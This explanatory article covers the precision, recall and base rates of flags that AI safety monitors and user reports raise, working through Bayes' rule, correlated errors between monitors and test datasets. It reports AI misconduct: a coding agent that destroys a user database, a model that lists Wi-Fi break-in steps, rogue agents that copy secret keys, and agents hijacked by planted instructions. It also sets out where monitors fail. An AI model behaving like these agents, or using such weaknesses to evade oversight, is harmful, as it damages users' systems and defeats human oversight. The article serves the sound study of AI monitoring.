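# How reliable incident flags are: precision and base rates of monitors and user reports for AI systems

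## Flags, incidents and the terms for measuring them

A flag is a signal that a particular message, session or account may involve unsafe behaviour. Some flags come from monitors, which are automated checks on an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or, where the developer can see it, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A monitor may be a small classifier (a program that only sorts text into categories) or a large language model that applies a written rubric. A user report is a flag from a person who used the system or was affected by it, and it may arrive through a button in the product, a support email or a newspaper story.

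A flag marks a suspected case of unsafe behaviour, while an incident is a case in which the best available review finds that the behaviour did occur. Many flags are never confirmed as incidents. Knowing how many are, and how many incidents go unflagged, helps a company decide whether to act on a flag immediately, for example by suspending an account, or investigate first.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring as nascent. The terms for measuring flags are older than AI monitoring, though, and most will be familiar to anyone who has read about medical screening.

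### One session, from flag to verdict

A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, with all its messages and actions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected thousands of real sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands for a developer. In one session, a developer wanted help setting up passwordless login. The agent edited the project's files for Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. The edit recreated the user pool, which stores the accounts of everyone who can log in. At turn 21 the developer wrote, with a lot of swearing, that the change had destroyed existing users' data. Two turns later the developer complained again, because an error message showed that the agent's next change would have deleted the pool again. The agent replied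 that it needed to stop touching the pool's configuration entirely.

The monitor in this case was a language model that reviewed whole sessions after they ended, looking for points where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. It needed the whole session because a complaint at turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction at turn 3. For each suspected breakdown, the model recorded a description, quotations tied to turn numbers, and a confidence score. Tang and colleagues dropped the records with low scores. Such a cut-off is called a threshold, the score above which a monitor raises a flag. Lowering it flags more incidents but also more harmless sessions.

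In a second pass, a language model checked whether the quotations in each record supported the claim, and it rejected a large part of the records. Some said that an agent had never carried out a task, when the agent might have done so through file edits that the log did not contain. In others, the session had ended before the agent could finish, or the claim depended on facts about the project that nobody could check from the transcript. Still others criticised an agent for a step to which the developer had never objected. A harmless case that looks like an incident is called a hard negative, and incomplete logs produce many of them.

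Two human experts independently read a random sample of the surviving records. They checked the quotations against the original sessions, judged whether each breakdown was genuine, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. Such a review produces a label, in the simplest case "incident" or "harmless".

The Terraform record remained after the second pass. A language model working from the researchers' codebook labelled it a violation of a developer's constraint, with damage to outside systems that was hard to reverse. The second half of that label is a severity level, which grades how serious the suspected behaviour is. The study's scale ran from no damage to lost effort and trust, then to system damage that a developer could easily undo, and finally to system damage that a developer could not easily undo. A separate grade covered damage that the log did not show. Most breakdowns in the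 collection fell in the milder grades. For example, one agent built a page that scrolled endlessly when the developer probably wanted numbered pages, which is more a nuisance than a safety problem. A company with more flags than reviewers needs grades like these for triage, which means deciding which flags to review, in what order and by whom.

### Four outcomes in 1,000 sessions

Each session has one of two labels and is either flagged or not, so four combinations are possible. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 coding sessions and reviewers then read all 1,000, including the unflagged ones. The numbers are invented, and real incidents are usually much rarer.

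| | Incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 81 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 90 |
| No flag | 19 (false negatives) | 891 (true negatives) | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all sessions that are incidents, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. It would be the same if there were no monitor.

Recall is the share of incidents that the monitor flagged. It flagged 81 of the 100 incidents in the first column, so its recall is 81%.

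Precision is the share of flags that are incidents. In the top row, 81 of the 90 flags are incidents, so precision is 90%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes precision as "how often the conversations flagged by our system really are unsafe", and adds that useful recall requires accepting some false positives.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags. The monitor flagged nine of the 900 harmless sessions, a rate of 1%.

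People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. The monitor in the table has a false positive rate of 1%, yet 10% of its flags are false, because its nine false flags are 1% of the 900 harmless sessions and 10% of the 90 flags. A claim that a monitor "is wrong 1% of the time" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies what the 1% is a share of. The gap between the two figures widens as incidents become rarer.

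Accuracy is the share of all sessions that the monitor sorted correctly, here 972 of 1,000. It is less useful than it sounds, because a monitor that never raised a flag would still score 900 of 1,000 while missing every incident.

The example fills in both rows of the table, but reviewers normally read only flagged sessions, so a company can fill in the top row and has to estimate the bottom one. It therefore knows its precision but not its recall. Tang and colleagues had two annotators read a small set of whole sessions to look for breakdowns that the extraction had missed. This check could not find every breakdown, because a developer who silently discarded the agent's work or repaired it by hand left no trace in the conversation.

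### What a flag is about

Using the table requires agreement on what the monitor is meant to detect. A flag may concern a dangerous request by a user, unsafe behaviour by the system, or harm in the world, and it can be right about one and wrong about another.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, illustrate the first two with a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers to help if the user has lost access to their own network. Another starts listing the steps. The request is the same both times, so a check on requests alone cannot tell the two conversations apart. Mishra and colleagues therefore give the request one label, which is fixed before any system replies, and give each pair of request and reply a second label, which depends on the model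 as well. Set beside the Terraform session, their example gives four cases:

| Case | Dangerous request? | Unsafe behaviour? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi question, system declines | Yes | No | None from the reply |
| Wi-Fi question, system lists the steps | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Login set-up, first change to the user pool | No | Yes | Yes, by the developer's account |
| Login set-up, next change, caught in time | No | Yes | None from this change |

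A monitor of requests would be right to flag both Wi-Fi conversations, as long as nobody treats its flags as evidence of what the system did. It would not flag the login session, because the developer had asked for nothing dangerous. A monitor of replies and actions might catch the Terraform changes, but it cannot show whether the person with the Wi-Fi instructions used them.

Some newer safeguards assess the request and the reply separately. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that separately judges whether the request is safe, whether the reply is safe and whether the reply is a refusal. If it detects a refusal, it counts the reply as safe regardless of the reply's safety score. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) assigns severity levels to both the request and the reply, and in one of its examples an abusive message at severity 3 receives a reply at severity 0. In the collections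 from which Mishra and colleagues drew their requests, the label "dangerous request" sometimes meant a harmful instruction and sometimes a prompt injection, which is text written to make a system disregard its existing instructions.

In law, the word "incident" has a different sense, based mainly on harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposes in *Name it to tame it* to call an event an "AI incident" only if it leads to actual harm, such as injury or property damage, and to call a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard". The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, including death, serious harm to health and serious harm to property or the environment, although the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in that definition vague or undefined. The second Terraform change was a hazard by the OECD's wording,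 but it was an incident by the definition at the start of this section, because the agent did the unsafe thing and only the developer's attention prevented the damage.

### What counts as one case

Every percentage above is a share of sessions. A monitor could instead count messages, users or accounts, which would change the percentages.

The base rate depends on whether it is counted by message, session or user. Suppose that 200 people ran the 1,000 invented sessions, that each session contained 20 messages from the system, and that each incident was a single unsafe message. If the 100 incidents occurred in sessions run by 50 of those people, the same incidents give a base rate of 0.5% of messages, 10% of sessions or 25% of users. OpenAI published its estimates for possible signs of psychosis or mania in ChatGPT conversations both as a share of the people active in a given week and as a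 share of messages, and the share of people was larger.

The false positive rate also depends on the unit counted. A monitor that checks every message has 20 chances to raise a false flag in a harmless session of 20 messages, so a rate of 1% per message means a rate well above 1% per session. Counting by account is difficult because one person may hold several accounts and a whole company may share one. In the Terraform case, the researchers recorded the repeated changes as one episode, but counting actions would have given at least two. Figures for two monitors are comparable only if they use the same unit.

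### The reviewer's label

Precision and recall both depend on labels, which are someone's judgement, and reviewers could label the Terraform record differently. The codebook limits its category to agents that violate an explicit constraint, but the record describes a constraint that the agent should have inferred once the data loss became visible. The published quotations include no earlier instruction to leave the user pool alone. One reviewer might say that the agent acted unsafely from the first change, because it should have checked what the change would delete. Another might say that the unsafe behaviour began at turn 21, when the developer made the loss plain. A third might want to know whether the developer had approved the first change before it ran, which the published excerpt does not make clear.

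Clear instructions reduce disagreement among reviewers but do not eliminate it. Mishra and colleagues asked two people whether the same replies complied with a malicious intent, and one marked clearly more of them as harmful than the other did. OpenAI reports that even clinicians sometimes disagreed about whether a reply to a person in distress was acceptable.

Changing the reviewers can change precision substantially. Suppose a second team reviews the 90 flags in the table and accepts 72 as incidents, where the first team accepted 81. Precision falls from 90% to 80%, although the monitor and the sessions are the same. Researchers often call a set of reviewed labels a "gold standard" or "ground truth", but these are labels that some people agreed on after reading a transcript that may have been incomplete. Increasingly, the reviewer is a language model. Mishra and colleagues checked one against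 their two annotators on a sample, then used it to label the whole collection. This is reasonable for a collection of that size, but any consistent error the model makes affects every figure calculated from its labels.

### Who reads flags

Developers of AI models are best placed to interpret flags because they can run monitors on their own traffic and look up the session behind each flag. Deployers, who build someone else's model into a product, see what happens in that product and often know better than the developer what its users were trying to do. Outside researchers depend on what others release. Tang and colleagues used logs that software developers had placed in public repositories or agreed to share, so their data leaves out most private and corporate work. Rao and colleagues include who should monitor, and how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring, among the field's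 open questions.

AI developers pass on to regulators far fewer incidents than they collect. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice commits the developers that sign it to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report serious incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the event. This duty does not cover near misses, such as a destructive change that a developer catches in time.

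## Why most flags are false when the behaviour is rare

The monitor in the 1,000-session example had a precision of 90%, but one in ten of those sessions was an incident. When incidents are much rarer, the same monitor raises about as many false flags but far fewer true ones, so its precision falls.

Suppose a company runs a monitor over a million sessions, one in 10,000 of which is an incident, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The base rate is invented, but real ones can be this low. OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. The million sessions contain 100 incidents, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is 9,999.

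| | Incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No flag | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are true, a precision of 0.9%. A reviewer would have to read about 112 flags to find one incident, even though the monitor classifies 99% of sessions correctly.

Most people guess a much higher number. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* attributes this to the base rate fallacy, in which people give too much weight to the evidence about one case and too little to how common such cases are. A positive result from a 99% accurate test feels close to proof, and people ignore how rare the disease is.

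### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives a monitor's precision from its recall, its false positive rate and the base rate. The derivation needs only the counts in the table. Out of any number of sessions, the share that are both incidents and flagged is recall × base rate. The share that are harmless but flagged is false positive rate × (1 − base rate). All flags come from one group or the other, so:

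precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, this is 0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), which again gives 0.9%. Changing only the base rate shows how much of a monitor's precision comes from the traffic it reads:

| Base rate | True flags per million sessions | False flags per million sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
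| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The table assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same as incidents become rarer. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, make the same assumption when they use this formula to predict how detectors would perform if few sessions were under attack. The assumption is reasonable if only the number of incidents changes, but it fails if the mix of harmless sessions changes too, because a monitor makes more mistakes on hard negatives than on ordinary traffic. In their tests, changing only the share of hard negatives moved one detector's precision between about 4% and 12%.

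The formula also shows that when incidents are rare, reducing false positives improves precision far more than catching more incidents does. If the monitor in the million-session example caught every incident, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Halving its false positive rate would roughly double its precision, to 1.8%. To reach 50% precision, it could raise no more than 90 false flags on 999,900 harmless sessions, a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. That rate is about 111 times lower than its current one, and the monitor would have to reach it with no loss of recall.

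### The same rule in odds

Bayes' rule is easier to use in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. In this form:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × recall / false positive rate

In the example, the odds that a random session is an incident are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. The odds that a flagged session is an incident are therefore 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111.

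The starting odds depend on the traffic, so a company that knows some sessions are riskier than others can raise precision without changing the monitor or its multiplier of 90. Suppose that one in 100 sessions is an incident when an agent has permission to delete a customer's data. The odds are then 1 to 99 before a flag and 90 to 99 after it, which gives a precision of 48%. Scientific American makes the same point about medicine. A doctor usually orders a test for a patient who already has symptoms, and a positive result is much more likely to be correct for that patient than for someone chosen at random.

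### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced the same problem with intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to programs that read a network's logs and raise an alarm when someone seems to be breaking in. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log entries a day and one security officer who also had other duties. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten log entries, so 20 of the million entries contained traces of an intrusion.

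On these assumptions, a system that detected every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. If it detected only 70% of intrusions, precision would be about 58%. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, however, precision would fall to about 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

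Axelsson checked the 2% by counting alarms. If ten log entries make one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, and a false positive rate of one in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms alongside two real ones. One officer could perhaps investigate 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson thought the officer would stop investigating them because almost all would be false. He therefore argued that a site should judge its false alarms against the number of intrusions it expects rather than the number of harmless events.

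This last step depends on how people react to false alarms, and he had little evidence about that. He knew of no experiments with security staff, so he relied on research about operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took this research to suggest that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. His view of what precision is good enough depends on that claim, though his arithmetic does not.

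Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests of intrusion detectors. Several had false positive rates between ten and 1,000 times too high. A few came close to what he required, but he doubted that their results would apply to other networks, partly because one set of tests had used simulated traffic. He expected the problem to persist, since faster computers would log more harmless activity while intrusions were unlikely to grow at the same pace. AI systems may differ, because their incidents could grow in step with use. The base rate and precision would then stay the same while the number of flags rose.

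### What a second check adds

A company could check the 10,089 flags again before a person reads them. Suppose a second monitor, also with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, reads only the flagged sessions, and its errors are independent, so it is no more likely to be wrong about a session when the original monitor was wrong. It keeps 81 of the 90 true flags and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, but nine more incidents are missed. Each monitor multiplies the odds that a flagged session is a real incident by 90. A third independent check with the same error rates would leave about 73 true flags and one false one, which would almost eliminate the base rate problem.

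Real checks help much less because their errors are not independent. The next monitor tends to flag the same harmless sessions as the original one because those sessions look like incidents. For instance, an incomplete log can mislead every monitor that reads it.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They asked models to pick the better of two answers and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. They calculated the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models err on exactly the same items. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

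A correlation can be turned into a number of surviving flags. If two monitors have the same false positive rate, the share of one monitor's false flags that the other repeats is:

false positive rate + correlation × (1 − false positive rate)

With a false positive rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.56, the second monitor repeats about 56% of the first monitor's false flags, compared with 1% for an independent monitor. The table shows the million-session example with three correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, using the same correlation for missed incidents. The second and third rows involve open-weight models, which anyone can download, and those in the study were small.

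| Pair of checks | Correlation of errors | True flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| One leading model, one open-weight model | 0.07 | 82 | 793 | 9% |
| Two open-weight models | 0.21 | 83 | 2,179 | 4% |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 86 | 5,643 | 1.5% |

These figures are only an illustration. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from recognising unsafe behaviour, the models in the study had error rates far above 1%, and errors on harmless sessions may be more or less correlated than errors in general. Still, the table shows that a small correlation can remove much of the gain. A correlation of 0.07, which would look negligible in most research, multiplies the surviving false flags by eight.

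Adding more models helps less than the number of votes suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate that ten votes from their open-weight models carried about as much information as 3.5 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reaches a similar result on a different task, judging how one sentence relates to another. Its panel of nine models from seven families did not meaningfully outperform the best single member.

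A second check from another company may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, which would favour switching suppliers, but also that accurate models share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as models from one company. Mixing strong and weak models gave them more independent information, but the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate than that of three strong models.

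Switching to a different kind of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which grade text against a rubric faster and more cheaply. The two kinds made many of the same errors, and passing cases from one to the other gained little. Possible reasons include a rubric that both kinds read too literally, unwritten conventions, and disagreement among the people who labelled the data. A better model will not fix errors that come from the rubric or the labels.

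*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that the original monitor's score, which would be the easiest second check, is often similar for true and false alarms about agents, so reviewing the highest scores first or raising the threshold does not reliably separate them. The paper proposes comparing flagged sessions with a small set of sessions already known to be safe, but ordinary safe sessions may look quite unlike the safe sessions that trigger alarms.

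A second check should work better when it uses evidence that the original monitor did not have. In the Terraform case, a reviewer would have learned more by checking whether the user pool still existed than by rereading the transcript.

### From messages to sessions

The calculations so far use error rates per session, but many monitors score every message or action. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, uses a language model to check each action an agent takes and flags the whole session if any action looks suspicious.

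Suppose that such a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% per message. If its errors are independent, the probability that a harmless session of 50 messages raises no flag is 0.999^50, or 95.1%. The monitor therefore flags 4.9% of these sessions, compared with 1% in the million-session example. Across a million sessions, it would raise about 48,800 false flags, and with a recall of 90% per session its precision would be about 0.2%.

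Errors within one session are rarely independent. If a novelist is writing about a poisoning, the monitor may misread most of the messages or none of them. If, at the extreme, it misreads either every message in a session or none, the false-flag rate per session stays at 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% per message can therefore mean anything from 0.1% to 4.9% per session, and a company can only find out which by testing on whole sessions.

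Longer sessions are also more likely to be falsely flagged. If errors are independent, a harmless session of 200 messages has an 18% chance of a false flag, so false flags will be concentrated among the heaviest users. Recall also rises with length if the unsafe behaviour continues over several messages, because the monitor has several chances to detect it. A monitor that catches half of all unsafe messages will catch about 88% of incidents that contain three of them, again assuming independent errors.

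*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect in an experiment. The experiment concerned wrong answers rather than unsafe behaviour, but the statistical problem is the same. After each step of an agent's work, a language model estimated the probability that the agent would reach the right answer, and the researchers stopped the agent if the estimate fell below a threshold. On one set of questions, a threshold intended to stop at most 40% of the runs that would have succeeded stopped 60% of them. On another set, the same approach stayed within its limit, so repeated checking does not always stop too many successful runs, but the threshold cannot be relied on to prevent it.

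To remedy this, they set the threshold on whole runs. They take known successful runs, record the most suspicious score in each, and choose a threshold that only the tolerated share of those scores would cross. With the model's plain scores, this cut the false alarm rate from 60% to 12%, but it also cut the share of failing runs caught from 84% to 36%. They did better with a statistic based on the odds form of Bayes' rule, which measures how much more likely the whole series of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. With it, they caught 78% of failing runs at a false alarm rate of 31%.

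Guaranteeing a very low false positive rate takes many test sessions. To guarantee a rate of α with a risk of error δ, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs. The million-session monitor would need a false positive rate of 0.009% to reach a precision of 50%, and guaranteeing that rate would take about 33,000 harmless sessions if the company accepts a 5% risk of being wrong. A company that has tested its monitor on 1,000 harmless sessions cannot know whether the rate is that low, even if the monitor flagged none of them.

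### Estimating the base rate from flags

Companies also use flags to estimate how often unsafe behaviour occurs. The simplest estimate is the flag rate, the share of sessions that the monitor flags. In the example this is 1.01%, about 100 times the true base rate of 0.01%. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), warned epidemiologists against using this estimate and provided a correction that is now named after them.

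The correction rearranges the sum behind Bayes' rule. Flags come from incidents and from harmless sessions, so:

flag rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.01%, which is correct. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false positive rate changes the estimate greatly. If the company assumes a false positive rate of 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula returns 0.12%, about 12 times too high. If it assumes 1.1%, the formula returns a negative number. A mistake about recall matters far less, because assuming 80% when the truth is 90% makes the estimate only 13% too high.

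The same problem occurs in medical surveys. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, examines a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error, a measure of the likely sampling error, was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty came from the false positive rate, because the test's validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

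Language models used as monitors have the same weakness. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the correction relied on only three labelled examples of items that were not there, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction also becomes unstable whenever recall and the false positive rate are close together, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. A monitor that flags incidents hardly more often than harmless sessions is therefore of little use for estimating how many incidents there are.

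Low recall can instead make defects look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a monitor of customer-service-style agents that missed most of their defects and, in one set of conversations, raised no flags at all. No formula can recover a base rate from a flag rate of zero. Where the monitor did raise flags, the correction suggested that defects were three to six times as common as the flag rate implied. This estimate is rough because the study measured recall by defect type and the flag rate by conversation turn, and the formula needs both in the same unit.

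*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles false flags when it estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Language models label a random sample of views every day, and people check a random part of that sample to estimate the models' error rates. If 0.1% of views are violations and the false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the views that the models flag are not violations. Pinterest publishes the uncorrected figure internally while the false positive rate is small, and corrects it for the models' errors once that rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the million-session example, the false positive rate is 99% of the flag rate, so the uncorrected figure would be useless as an estimate of the base rate.

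A company can also work out the base rate without estimating the false positive rate. It can review a random sample of its flags to estimate precision, then calculate the base rate as flag rate × precision / recall. It still needs a figure for recall, and the sample needs to be large, because 1,000 flags from the example would contain only about nine incidents.

### Whether low precision makes a monitor useless

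A monitor with a precision of 0.9% can seem not worth running. Scientific American reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier objected for this reason to searching phone records and other data for signs of terrorism. He estimated that the search would produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real plot. The magazine also describes a 2017 football final in Cardiff where police scanned about 170,000 faces. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible suspects, and 2,297 of those flags were false, which is a precision of 7%. The false flags led to national news coverage and a legal dispute.

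A flag that is probably false can still be informative. In the million-session example, the flagged sessions are 1% of the total but contain 90% of the incidents. Reviewers who read all 10,089 of them would find 90 incidents, compared with an expected one in the same number of randomly chosen sessions. False flags may also be useful. When specialists at Pinterest examined the models' false positives, they typically found borderline material rather than innocent content, though false flags on AI sessions may not follow the same pattern.

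Most fire alarms are also false, as Scientific American points out, and people keep using them because leaving a building for ten minutes does little harm compared with a fire. Whether a monitor is useful therefore depends on its precision, on how much harm a missed incident would do, and on what happens to the people behind the 9,999 false flags.

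## Tests of monitors on constructed datasets

Most published figures for a monitor's recall and false positive rate come from constructed datasets, which are collections of labelled cases that researchers wrote, generated or selected for the test. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate the coding-agent sessions in *StepShield*. They give four reasons for not using real sessions: companies will not release their logs, genuine cases are too rare for statistics, real incidents lack a matching harmless session, and running malicious agents on purpose would be unethical.

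Many of these datasets consist of pairs. For StepShield, a model wrote two sessions for each task, one in which the agent does the job faithfully and one in which it works normally until a chosen step, then misbehaves, for example by copying secret keys to an outside server. Because both sessions share a task, a monitor cannot score well just by recognising risky tasks. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses pairs, partly because it is often impossible to tell whether a real failure was a deliberate trick or incompetence. It includes only tasks where the two versions differ clearly, which makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves out the doubtful cases common in real review queues.

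Pairing also makes unsafe behaviour very common in these datasets. Half of the 3,010 cases in AutoMonitor-Bench are unsafe. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' work and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

A high share of incidents in a test set inflates a monitor's precision. One monitor that Felicia and colleagues tested, the small OpenAI model o4-mini, caught 88% of rogue sessions and flagged 0.9% of clean ones. The test set had equal numbers of each, so the precision was 99%. If only one in 1,000 sessions were rogue, the same rates would give a precision of about 9%. That estimate is uncertain because the 0.9% comes from about one false flag in 108 clean sessions.

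### What AUROC measures

Researchers often compare monitors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen incident scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The AUROC is 1 for a monitor that ranks every incident above every harmless case and 0.5 for one that scores cases at random.

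The base rate does not affect AUROC, which compares one incident with one harmless case at a time. An AUROC of 0.879 means that the incident scores higher in about 88 of every 100 comparisons. If one session in 1,000 is an incident, there are 999 harmless sessions for each incident, and on average about 121 of them will score higher than the incident. A reviewer working down from the highest score would have to read those first.

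AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. For example, two monitors could both have an AUROC of 0.75. Monitor A scores half of all incidents above every harmless session and spreads the other half randomly among the harmless sessions. Monitor B scores every incident above 75% of harmless sessions and below the other 25%. A company could use monitor A to catch half of its incidents without any false flags. With monitor B, it would have to flag a quarter of its harmless traffic before catching any incidents. When incidents are rare, recall at a very low false positive rate is therefore more useful than AUROC. In the audit by Abbasi and colleagues, only one of the eleven evaluations reported recall at a fixed false positive rate, which was 1%.

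### From a good ranking to mostly false flags

Abbasi and colleagues also ran their own tests of detectors for hijacked agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the emails, web pages and other material it reads. The team's main dataset, AgentDrift, contains synthetic records of agents doing email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. They tested the detectors on 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what precision would be if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

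Each trained detector used a threshold set to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in its training data. AlignmentCheck has no training stage, so it used its own rule for flagging a session. It was run on two underlying models.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% | Flags per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool counts and simple features such as session length | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% | 203 |
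| Neural network on the order of tool calls and the same features | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 58 |
| Text classifier on all the words in the session | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5% | 324 |

The logistic regression, a simple statistical model, has a high AUROC, but most of its flags are false. Of 1,000 sessions, 20 are hijacked. The model flags about 15 of these and about 188 of the 980 harmless ones, or 12.2 false flags for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, precision would be 0.4%, or one true flag in 250. The neural network's AUROC is only slightly higher, but its precision is three times as high because its false positive rate at the chosen threshold is a quarter as large.

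There are two reasons to distrust the text classifier's nearly perfect results. It raised no false flags on 825 harmless sessions, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a false positive rate of about 0.4%, which would mean a precision of only about 15% if one session in 1,000 were hijacked. The more serious problem is that the classifier learned differences in wording that real traffic would not have. The model that generated AgentDrift used a different template for each category of session. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the plainly benign training sessions and in only 5% of the hijacked ones.

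The 2% is also an assumption. Abbasi and colleagues calculated results for attack rates from 1% to 10%, and the size of their test set determined the 1% minimum.

### Which harmless cases the dataset contains

A false positive rate is an average over whatever harmless cases a dataset happens to include. In AgentDrift, 27% of the harmless test sessions are hard negatives. The logistic regression flags 11.8% of the plainly benign sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives, and its overall rate of 19.2% is the weighted average of the two. Changing the mix changes its precision, although the detector, the threshold and the 2% attack rate stay the same:

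| Harmless sessions in the test | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly benign only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

A test with only easy harmless cases will therefore make a monitor look better than it is, while one full of hard negatives may make it look worse than it would be in use. The mix should match the traffic the monitor will process. If a test reports false positive rates separately for easy cases and hard negatives, a company can weight them to match its own traffic. With 5% hard negatives, for instance, the logistic regression's false positive rate would be about 13% and its precision about 11%.

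Failed attacks, in which someone planted instructions that the agent did not carry out, are harder to classify. A flag on such a session is false if it concerns the agent's behaviour, but a security team would probably want to know about the attempt. The logistic regression flagged 22% of failed attacks. On a different dataset, AlignmentCheck flagged 21% of them when it ran on Llama 3.3 and 6% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Counting failed attacks as harmless favours the Claude version, while excluding them hides the difference between the two.

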